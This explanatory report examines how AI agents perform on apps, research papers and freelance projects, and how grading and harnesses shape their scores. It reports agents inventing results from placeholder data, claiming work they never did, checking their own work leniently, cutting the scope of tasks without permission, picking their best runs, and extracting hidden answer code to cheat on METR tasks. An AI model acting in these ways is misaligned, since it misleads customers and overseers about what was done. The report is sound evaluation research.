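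The paragraph also changed what the agents built. Among JavaScript apps whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents seem to have treated the requirement to protect passwords as a request for a password system. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of asking for security from the effect of asking for a larger app.

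A clean scan would not prove that an app is safe. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver, a program that searches for an input that triggers a fault. It proved 90 faults in a set of 250 short pieces of AI-written code, and six standard scanning tools missed 88 of them. Andročec's scanners included two of those tools, Semgrep and Bandit. Telling the AI to write secure code reduced the share of flawed pieces only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

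The two studies look for different things, so they don't contradict each other. Many of the faults that Blain and Noiseux proved were arithmetic and memory errors in C, a programming language that small websites seldom use directly. The models they tested were older and wrote single pieces of code, and the two researchers founded the company whose tool graded that code. Their proof shows only that a harmful input exists. Whether an attacker can get that input into the code depends on the rest of the app. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven selected flaws and succeeded with six.

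### Maintenance, real users and real data

All of these tests examine an app soon after the agent builds it. None covers later work, such as adding a feature after six months or updating a package that has become unsafe. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same code, has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. In results listed by Snorkel AI, the leading agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, pass 66% to 74% of the checkpoints on core requirements but only 14% to 16% by the benchmark's strictest standard. An agent that builds a good first version may therefore be poor at maintaining it.

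The test users are also undemanding. Vibe Code Bench runs each workflow with new accounts, invented names and simulated payments. The browser window is the size of a large computer screen, and the models have standing instructions not to design for phones. Hundreds of people may use a real app at once, some of them careless and a few hostile. Scans of live apps give some evidence about security under those conditions, but the tests in this section give almost none.

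The graders also do not check factual accuracy, so the battery site would get full marks if its buttons and links worked, even if every price were wrong.

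## Tests of finished products: research papers and reports

Readers can seldom check the claims in a research paper, because only the author has seen the experiments. When an agent writes the paper, its code, logs and result files usually stay on the computer where it worked, so a grader can compare them with the text. Unlike the app tests, tests of agent-written papers can therefore measure whether the content of a product matches the work behind it.

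### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems with no published answers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs a function faster than two existing methods. All the experiments run on a computer, so an agent could do the whole study in code.

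Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a written specification of the task, rather than just a short prompt. The specification covered the direction of the research, what had to stay the same as in the original study, what the agent was free to choose, the conditions for success, the files to hand in, and rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the agent's paper must trace to an entry in the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Every condition in the rubrics also appeared in the specification, so the agents could see in advance what the grader would check.

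They also had generous resources. Six of the tasks came with eight high-end graphics processors, all of them allowed internet access, and none had a time limit. When an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged the work complete.

A vague request therefore can't be the main explanation for what follows.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which examined each paper with its code and logs four times. A criterion counted as passed if at least three of the four judgments agreed that it was. The criteria belong to three conditions:

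- integrity: the paper matches the recorded work and contains no false or untraceable claims
- completeness: the paper and files include everything the specification required
- sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success

A paper met a condition only if it passed every one of that condition's criteria. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity condition, only one was complete, and none was sufficient.

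| Agent's model | Integrity criteria passed | Papers that passed all integrity criteria (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
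| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

The commonest integrity failures were these, and many papers had more than one:

- the paper described a method that differed from the code (90 papers)
- numbers in the paper contradicted the recorded evidence (85 papers)
- the paper claimed work that the agent had not done (68 papers)

The completeness result is less informative about the research itself. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 papers. The requirements included logs for each training run and a dated plan written before the final tests. Such a plan stops an author from choosing the test after seeing the results, but a paper can contain sound results without one.

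On sufficiency, 83 papers missed the scientific targets, 120 broke requirements about the method, and 104 had inadequate analysis. The problems are open, so nobody knows whether all the targets are achievable. Lee and colleagues did not have people attempt the same tasks, so we don't know how many human-written papers would pass.

### Agents that thought they had finished

To find out how the papers went wrong, Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs. They drew these from 105 papers by seven of the agents, leaving out the two newest, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They looked for three kinds of behaviour:

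- lenient self-verification, where the agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement (58 runs)
- insufficient backtracking, where it recognises a shortfall but reports it instead of trying to fix it (34 runs)
- self-directed scope reduction, where it replaces the required work with something smaller without permission (21 runs)

The clearest example of a lenient check comes from Claude Fable 5. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each. The program that launched the experiments included these families at only one of the settings, so four planned runs were missing from its list. Fable then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the first program instead of from the plan. The second program reported "41/41" runs complete. Fable trusted that result in its later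 reviews, and the four missing experiments never ran.

A battery agent would make the same mistake if its plan called for seven shops but it searched only five, listed those five, and then checked that it had a price from every shop on the list. The check would pass even though two shops were missing.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 reported that every check had passed after it counted typesetting errors, leftover placeholders and outdated phrases. These checks mostly tested whether the document looked finished, and a paper can pass them with its central result missing. About 300 steps later, the model found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features the paper claimed to use, and it corrected the table.

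The backtracking problem is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a new way of describing atoms for simulations of metals. Its method beat the existing one on one split of the data but did worse when it used the full set and on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve the method, Sol wrote the paper around these results. An honest report of a failed method can be useful science, but the task was to find a method that worked, and Sol stopped looking even though it had no deadline.

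After Claude Opus 5 proposed candidates, three of the researchers checked every classification. They initially agreed on 156 of 192 and settled the rest by discussion. But they chose the three behaviours in advance, and nearly all the papers they drew from had failed, so the audit can't show how often successful runs contain the same behaviours. The only comparison available is between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol showed lenient self-verification in six of its 12 audited runs, while the other six agents showed it in all 52 of theirs. Sol was also the only agent with any papers that passed on integrity. That fits the idea that careful checking helps, though Sol may also be better at research.

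When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, they found no meaningful relation between running time and the share of criteria passed. This is a poor test of whether errors compound, because a long run may contain more mistakes, more repairs, or just one slow simulation. It does suggest that removing the time limit is not enough to improve the papers if the agent decides when to stop.

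### Invented and misplaced numbers

When a number in a paper has no support, the agent may have invented it. In the spring of 2025, invention seemed to be the main problem. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research topics for *MLR-Bench* and had Claude Code, using the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, run experiments for ten of them. An LLM judge found that the results reported for eight of the ten came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. Later papers quote this result as 80%, a figure based on ten tasks and one old model.

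The logs showed that when a program crashed or a package was missing, the agent tended to make up plausible results and continue, even when instructed not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers caught some cases from the text alone. One pointed out that the paper reported 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judge, which also had the code, found more cases.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues found only two of 135 papers in which the agent had typed results into the code and presented them as computed. The two tests used different tasks, judges and definitions, so they don't measure a trend, but the 2026 agents seem to fail less blatantly.

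In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 135 papers to find out what the integrity failures were. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper on average. Papers failed criteria that compare the paper with the code 52% of the time, and criteria that trace numbers to their source 38% of the time. They failed criteria aimed at plain cheating, such as typing in results or using somebody else's code, about 1% of the time. In two typical cases, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

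The researchers then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 results. The agent's files contained a proper source for 158 of the results but not for the other 53. Of those 53, 47 did appear somewhere in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call such numbers misattributed. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of the results without a proper source are misattributed. They conclude that misattribution is a major failure in these papers and that invention is probably a lesser one.

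Some of the cases look like real mix-ups. One paper credited the new method with a score that belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat. Others reported the result of a single run as the average of three, or a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as a mean.

However, the 81% is weaker evidence than it appears. To test their methods, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed numbers by seven units in the last decimal place and searched the files for the altered versions. They found 88% of them, although the altered numbers were wrong by design. The files hold so many values that a plausible number an agent made up would often match one by chance. For example, one paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the matching entry in the files recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. That match looks like coincidence, and the number's true origin is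 unknown. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such unrelated matches as few, but they don't count them. Misattribution is evidently common in these papers, but the split between misattribution and invention is uncertain.

The six numbers that appeared nowhere are also inconclusive. An agent may have calculated them while writing and never saved them, or copied them from an earlier publication.

Whether agents mix up real results or invent them after a crash, the error is equally bad for a reader who relies on the number, but the two problems need different fixes. A harness can reduce mix-ups by inserting each number into the text directly from a labelled file. To prevent invented results, it has to stop the run when an experiment fails.

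### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, is nearly useless here. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. On the battery site, the equivalent would be confirming that "€3,000" occurs in the agent's notes without checking which battery cost that much.

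Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that checks provenance. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It collects each number from the paper together with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column heading and the caption.
2. It finds every value in the agent's result files that rounds to the same number.
3. It scores each match by how many words the two contexts share. If the paper's context has b different words and the two contexts together have a, the score is the number of shared words divided by √(a × b).
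4. It repeats the search with up to ten false numbers close to the real one. It certifies the real number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false one.

In one paper, "half-chain entropy" appeared near the number 0.8749. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and none of the false numbers was as good a match, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

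The program certified 85 numbers in the hand-checked samples, and 78 of them were correctly sourced. To reach this accuracy, it certified only about a quarter of all the results. In the sample that the researchers had set aside for the final test, 57% of the uncertified numbers also had a proper source. A pipeline could use the program to approve some numbers and send the rest to a person, but it would be a mistake to treat every unapproved number as false.

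Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human checkers had seen. It accepted 97% of the properly sourced numbers in the comparison sample, far more than the program did. But across all the samples it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the program accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. When both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52, so using both is a stronger check than using either alone.

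When the researchers ran the program on 99 of the papers, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (only four of which were in this group), 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% in the other agents'. The LLM judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 a high integrity score, yet the program certified just 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so an agent could score well by getting its headline results right even if the rest of the paper was hard to trace. They had too few hand-checked numbers from Opus 5.5 to test this.

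The program cannot assess whether the experiment behind a number was sound, and it would not detect selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI. Agents in that study ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. The conclusion of such a report can be wrong even if every number in it is real and correctly labelled.

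In reports that rely on published sources, citations let readers check the claims, as log files do in an experimental paper. A cited page may likewise exist and contain the right words without supporting the sentence. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a 2023 audit of AI search engines found that the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The newer research agents that Wen and colleagues tested did somewhat better or about the same. The studies count different things, so they can't show how much citations have improved, but they do show that the presence of a citation is weak evidence for a claim.

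### How much depends on the grading

Requiring a paper to pass every integrity criterion makes moderate differences between agents look very large. If an agent passes each of 18 criteria 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, about 70% of its papers will pass them all. If it passes each criterion 90% of the time, about 15% will. This is the pⁿ formula from the theory section, applied to criteria instead of steps. The table shows a gap of roughly that size between GPT-6 Astra, which had 11 papers pass, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had four.

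A more lenient rule does not help the weaker agents. If a paper has to meet only 90% of the integrity criteria, which typically allows one failure, 31 papers pass instead of 21, but all of them come from the same three agents. The 114 papers that failed missed about four criteria each on average, so most did not fail on a technicality. For sufficiency, no paper passed under the strict rule, but 12 met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success.

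The choice of judge matters more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven that the original judge had failed and failed one that the original judge had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, about 84 would fail instead of 114, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample. Nobody has worked out which judge was right in the disputed cases.

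The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, might also have favoured its own papers, which ranked first. But the second judge also failed OpenAI's agents on the fewest criteria, so favouritism alone doesn't explain their lead. The second judge was most lenient towards the agents from its own maker, Anthropic, but with 30 papers the difference could be chance.

Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the opinions of the scientists, who read papers without knowing which agent had written them. The grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the other weaknesses the scientists raised, and the judge's assessment matched theirs on 83% of those covered. But because the comparison began with the scientists' criticisms, it is better at revealing a judge that overlooks faults than one that finds too many. None of the questions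 was specifically about whether the paper was honest.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe the 114 papers as "not honest". That seems the wrong word for most of what the judge found, because dishonesty normally implies an intention to mislead, and the criteria test only whether the text matches the record. An agent that reports ten repetitions after running nine may have copied the number from its plan. It's also unclear how a human laboratory would do under the same inspection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program recalculated published statistics in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

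"Unfaithful to the record" would be a more accurate description of the papers than "dishonest", but it is still a serious fault in a product that nobody reviews before publication. The milder term doesn't make the papers more usable, because a reader who has only the finished text can't tell which numbers are wrong, and 68 of the papers described work that never took place.

### Papers judged by the researchers who asked the question

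A paper can be faithful to its record and still not be worth publishing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a model have changed from the data it was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

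The paper on personas scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the paper on changing data scored 1. Both scores mean rejection. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model and found that none worked. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it concluded from this that no such signal could exist.

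The agents were much better at the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete documents. People stepped in three times: to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The problems began when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent used small tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then did not try a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110 hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

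The harness's reviewer detected many faults but prompted few repairs, so poor checking was not the main cause here. This reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The writing agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also had access to outside AI review tools, and when the most lenient of these recommended acceptance, they cited that recommendation in their final reports.

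Even so, the experiment can't show that the reviewer agent is a good judge of research. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents started with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the tests failed. Five times, a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check such work, caught it each time.

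This seems to conflict with the integrity grades, where all 15 papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Lee and colleagues failed. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while under the integrity criteria a paper also fails if it gives the wrong number of training rounds. The instruction to double-check may also have helped. The same model can apparently avoid deliberate misrepresentation and still write papers that don't match its records.

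Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own answers, which they had worked on for months. Kirgis and colleagues also note that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same problems, including weak experiments and no new contribution. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

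## Why demonstrated performance exceeds everyday performance

Kirgis and colleagues reported on both papers their agents wrote, even though human reviewers rejected both, but a company demonstrating a pipeline can choose what to show. The product in the video may be the best of several runs, made with a harness and a task that suit the model, and with people helping off screen. A viewer usually can't tell which of these apply. However, researchers have run the same systems under different conditions and shown how much each condition can change the result.

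### Showing the best run

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for k attempts

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If each run independently has a 70% chance of producing a good product, a company that runs a prompt five times has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one good product to show (pass@5). A customer who needs the next five products to be good has a 17% chance of getting them (pass^5).

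A best-of-five demonstration is also poor evidence about p. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would produce at least one success in five attempts 83% of the time, so one good product hardly distinguishes it from the 70% agent. The same product would be better evidence if the viewer knew it came from the only attempt, because the 70% agent is more than twice as likely as the 30% agent to succeed in one try.

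These figures apply when every task is equally hard. The table shows the results for an agent with the same 70% average when some tasks are harder than others.

| Success rates behind the 70% average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 99.8% | 17% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 40% on the other half | 96% | 51% |
| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |

For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, and raises pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents given full briefs succeeded in 76.5% of runs. If every combination of task, model and harness had had that success rate, 99% of combinations would have succeeded at least once in three runs and 45% would have succeeded all three times. The actual figures were 85% and 67%.

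In the bottom row of the table, running a prompt again doesn't improve the result. The company can still get a perfect demonstration by choosing one of the seven easy tasks. A customer who repeats that prompt will get the same good result, so the demonstration misleads only customers who want something else.

### The same analysis 480 times

People can show the best run only if they can recognise it. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, point out that pass@k suits software engineering, where it may be enough for one of several programs to pass the tests. It suits data analysis less well, because several runs can look equally sound and reach different conclusions.

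They had six models analyse 3,718 government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to write code that combined 12 yearly files, identified reappointments, calculated how often each department reappointed people, tested whether that rate was related to the number of appointments, and drew a chart. The instructions resembled a manager's request to a junior analyst, so they left some choices open. Cui and Alexander ran 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature ten times each. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words.)

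The finished files almost always had the right columns and plausible values, but the numbers varied, sometimes even between runs with identical settings and a temperature of zero. The differences tended to begin in data preparation, where runs varied in how they ordered tied records and handled missing department names, and some left out files. Most runs found no clear relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few produced results that a reader could take as statistically significant. Someone could run the analysis ten times and show only the most interesting result in a tidy chart.

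Human analysts also reach different conclusions. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Running a model again costs much less than adding another team, which makes it easier both to check a result and to discard an unwanted one.

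Cui and Alexander also compared one combined prompt, which requested a single program for the whole analysis, with a chain of five prompts, each requesting a program for one stage. Runs with the combined prompt tended to finish more often. Gemini Flash 3 finished every time with the combined prompt and never with the chain, because the second program it wrote in the chain always mishandled a file path.

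Their main explanation is that an error at any stage stops all the later stages. That can't be the whole explanation, since a crash stops a single program too. They also mention that a model writing everything at once can keep the parts consistent. This fits the Gemini failures better, because the second stage is the first that has to open a file made by another program. An agent would probably have read the error message and corrected the path, but these models got only one attempt. The experiment shows that splitting up a job can create new faults between stages, but it covers only one task, and the gap between 100% and 0% is likely larger than it would be in a pipeline that can retry.

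### The harness behind the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the player's efficiency with that of people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

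The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it. At every setting, changing the harness added more than 35 points, and the adapter runs cost less.

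OpenAI had already investigated why the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

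It isn't clear which of Astra's scores is closer to everyday performance. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard harness probably understates what Astra can do for people who use those products. For people who use Astra through another company's pipeline, performance depends on that company's harness. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so the gap between the scores may be much larger or smaller for websites or reports.

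Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, and the outlet itself, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92.

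### What counts as success

The rules for scoring a run can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what happens to such runs:

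- if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- if METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours)
- if they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

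The strict rule is the most relevant for a pipeline that publishes without review, because a trick that satisfies the check doesn't help the customer. Suppose a battery pipeline must attach a working link to every price. An agent could pass by linking to the seller's home page each time, even though the links would support none of the prices. The strict rule may still understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if no shortcut had been available. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

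A product can also pass a fair test and still be unacceptable to the people who have to use it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the code passes hidden automatic tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

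The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That figure accounts for inconsistent reviewing. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the approval rates for AI changes by 0.68. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

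Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Someone who orders a battery website may never read its code, so bad style would cause trouble only when the site had to be changed.

The agents had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

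### Tests that reject correct work

Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Software engineers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention.

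The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, not to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of the problem descriptions or the original solutions from memory, which means that it had seen some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI's audit doesn't show whether the leaked solutions raised scores more than the faulty tests lowered them.

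The faulty tests also affect METR's comparison. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, after a small check found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem in 27. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases may be more common. If they are, the true gap between test scores and approval is smaller than 24 points. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes doesn't depend on this assumption.

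OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work can pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for most of those points, because the human reviewers chose them as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

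Tight time limits can lower scores as well, although the limit in Huang and colleagues' experiment made little difference.

### Choosing the task

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done professionally. The projects come from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and include architecture, animation, product design, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its product with the professional's. The agent succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. A client might accept something worse at a much lower price, so the index probably misses some useful work.

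When Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results:

- Claude Fable 5: 15.8%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 8.3%
- GPT-5.5: 6.3%

A weak set-up is unlikely to explain these low scores. The agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at the launch, so part of the improvement may come from the more generous conditions. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

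The agents' early successes were mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. A company could fill a demonstration with real logos and sound effects that are typical of its agent's work, and a customer who then ordered a floor plan would probably be disappointed. Results also differ greatly between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.6% of the workflows in its web apps on Vibe Code Bench, but succeeded on 4.2% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks used different harnesses, and passing most of an app's workflows is a lower standard than matching a professional's whole product.

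The customer could not have predicted failure from the length of the job, because success rates on the index did not fall as human working time increased. The agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long jobs in minutes. Time horizons, which describe performance on software tasks fairly well, are therefore a poor measure for this mix of work.

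One client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. The client would not have noticed this from the picture, and a grader had to open the 3D model to find out.

The Center for AI Safety also built an LLM judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older systems matched the human pass rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A company that relied on such a judge could in good faith announce a success rate two or three times too high, and the error would be largest for its newest model.

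These scores go out of date quickly. The best result on the index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. With ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Someone who judged a current pipeline by last year's benchmarks would probably underestimate it, even if last year's demonstrations had made them too optimistic at the time.

### Help from people

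The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index worked without human help, but in ordinary use people often correct an agent partway through, and the finished product doesn't show these corrections. Kirgis and colleagues listed the three times people stepped in during their experiment, but someone who posts a video of a finished app doesn't have to disclose any such help.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examined tasks that agents had completed successfully for OpenAI's own research staff and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of these tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the agents still needed considerable steering, especially on complex tasks.

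The figure counts a brief correction the same as an intervention that prevented failure, and some researchers may have stepped in only to save time. It therefore does not mean that half of the tasks would have failed without help. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks and half of those successes involved an intervention, the success rate without help would be between 40% and 80%. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those where the outcome was uncertain.

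The people who intervened worked in an AI company's research organisation and had chosen which tasks to give to an agent. They probably knew what a good result looked like and could often tell when the agent had gone wrong. Someone who orders a battery website would have to notice that the agent was comparing prices that include tax with prices that don't, and might not know to check for this.

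## Observations of pipelines in use and surveys of their users

Organisations outside the AI laboratories also tend to keep people closely involved when they use agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed their answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. For 60 of these systems, the builders said how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% the agent took at most ten steps (parts of the paper say "fewer than ten"), and in 47% it took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

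By the pⁿ formula, an agent with 95% accuracy per step has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, compared with 36% for 20 steps. A person who checks the work after the tenth step can correct any mistakes before they spread.

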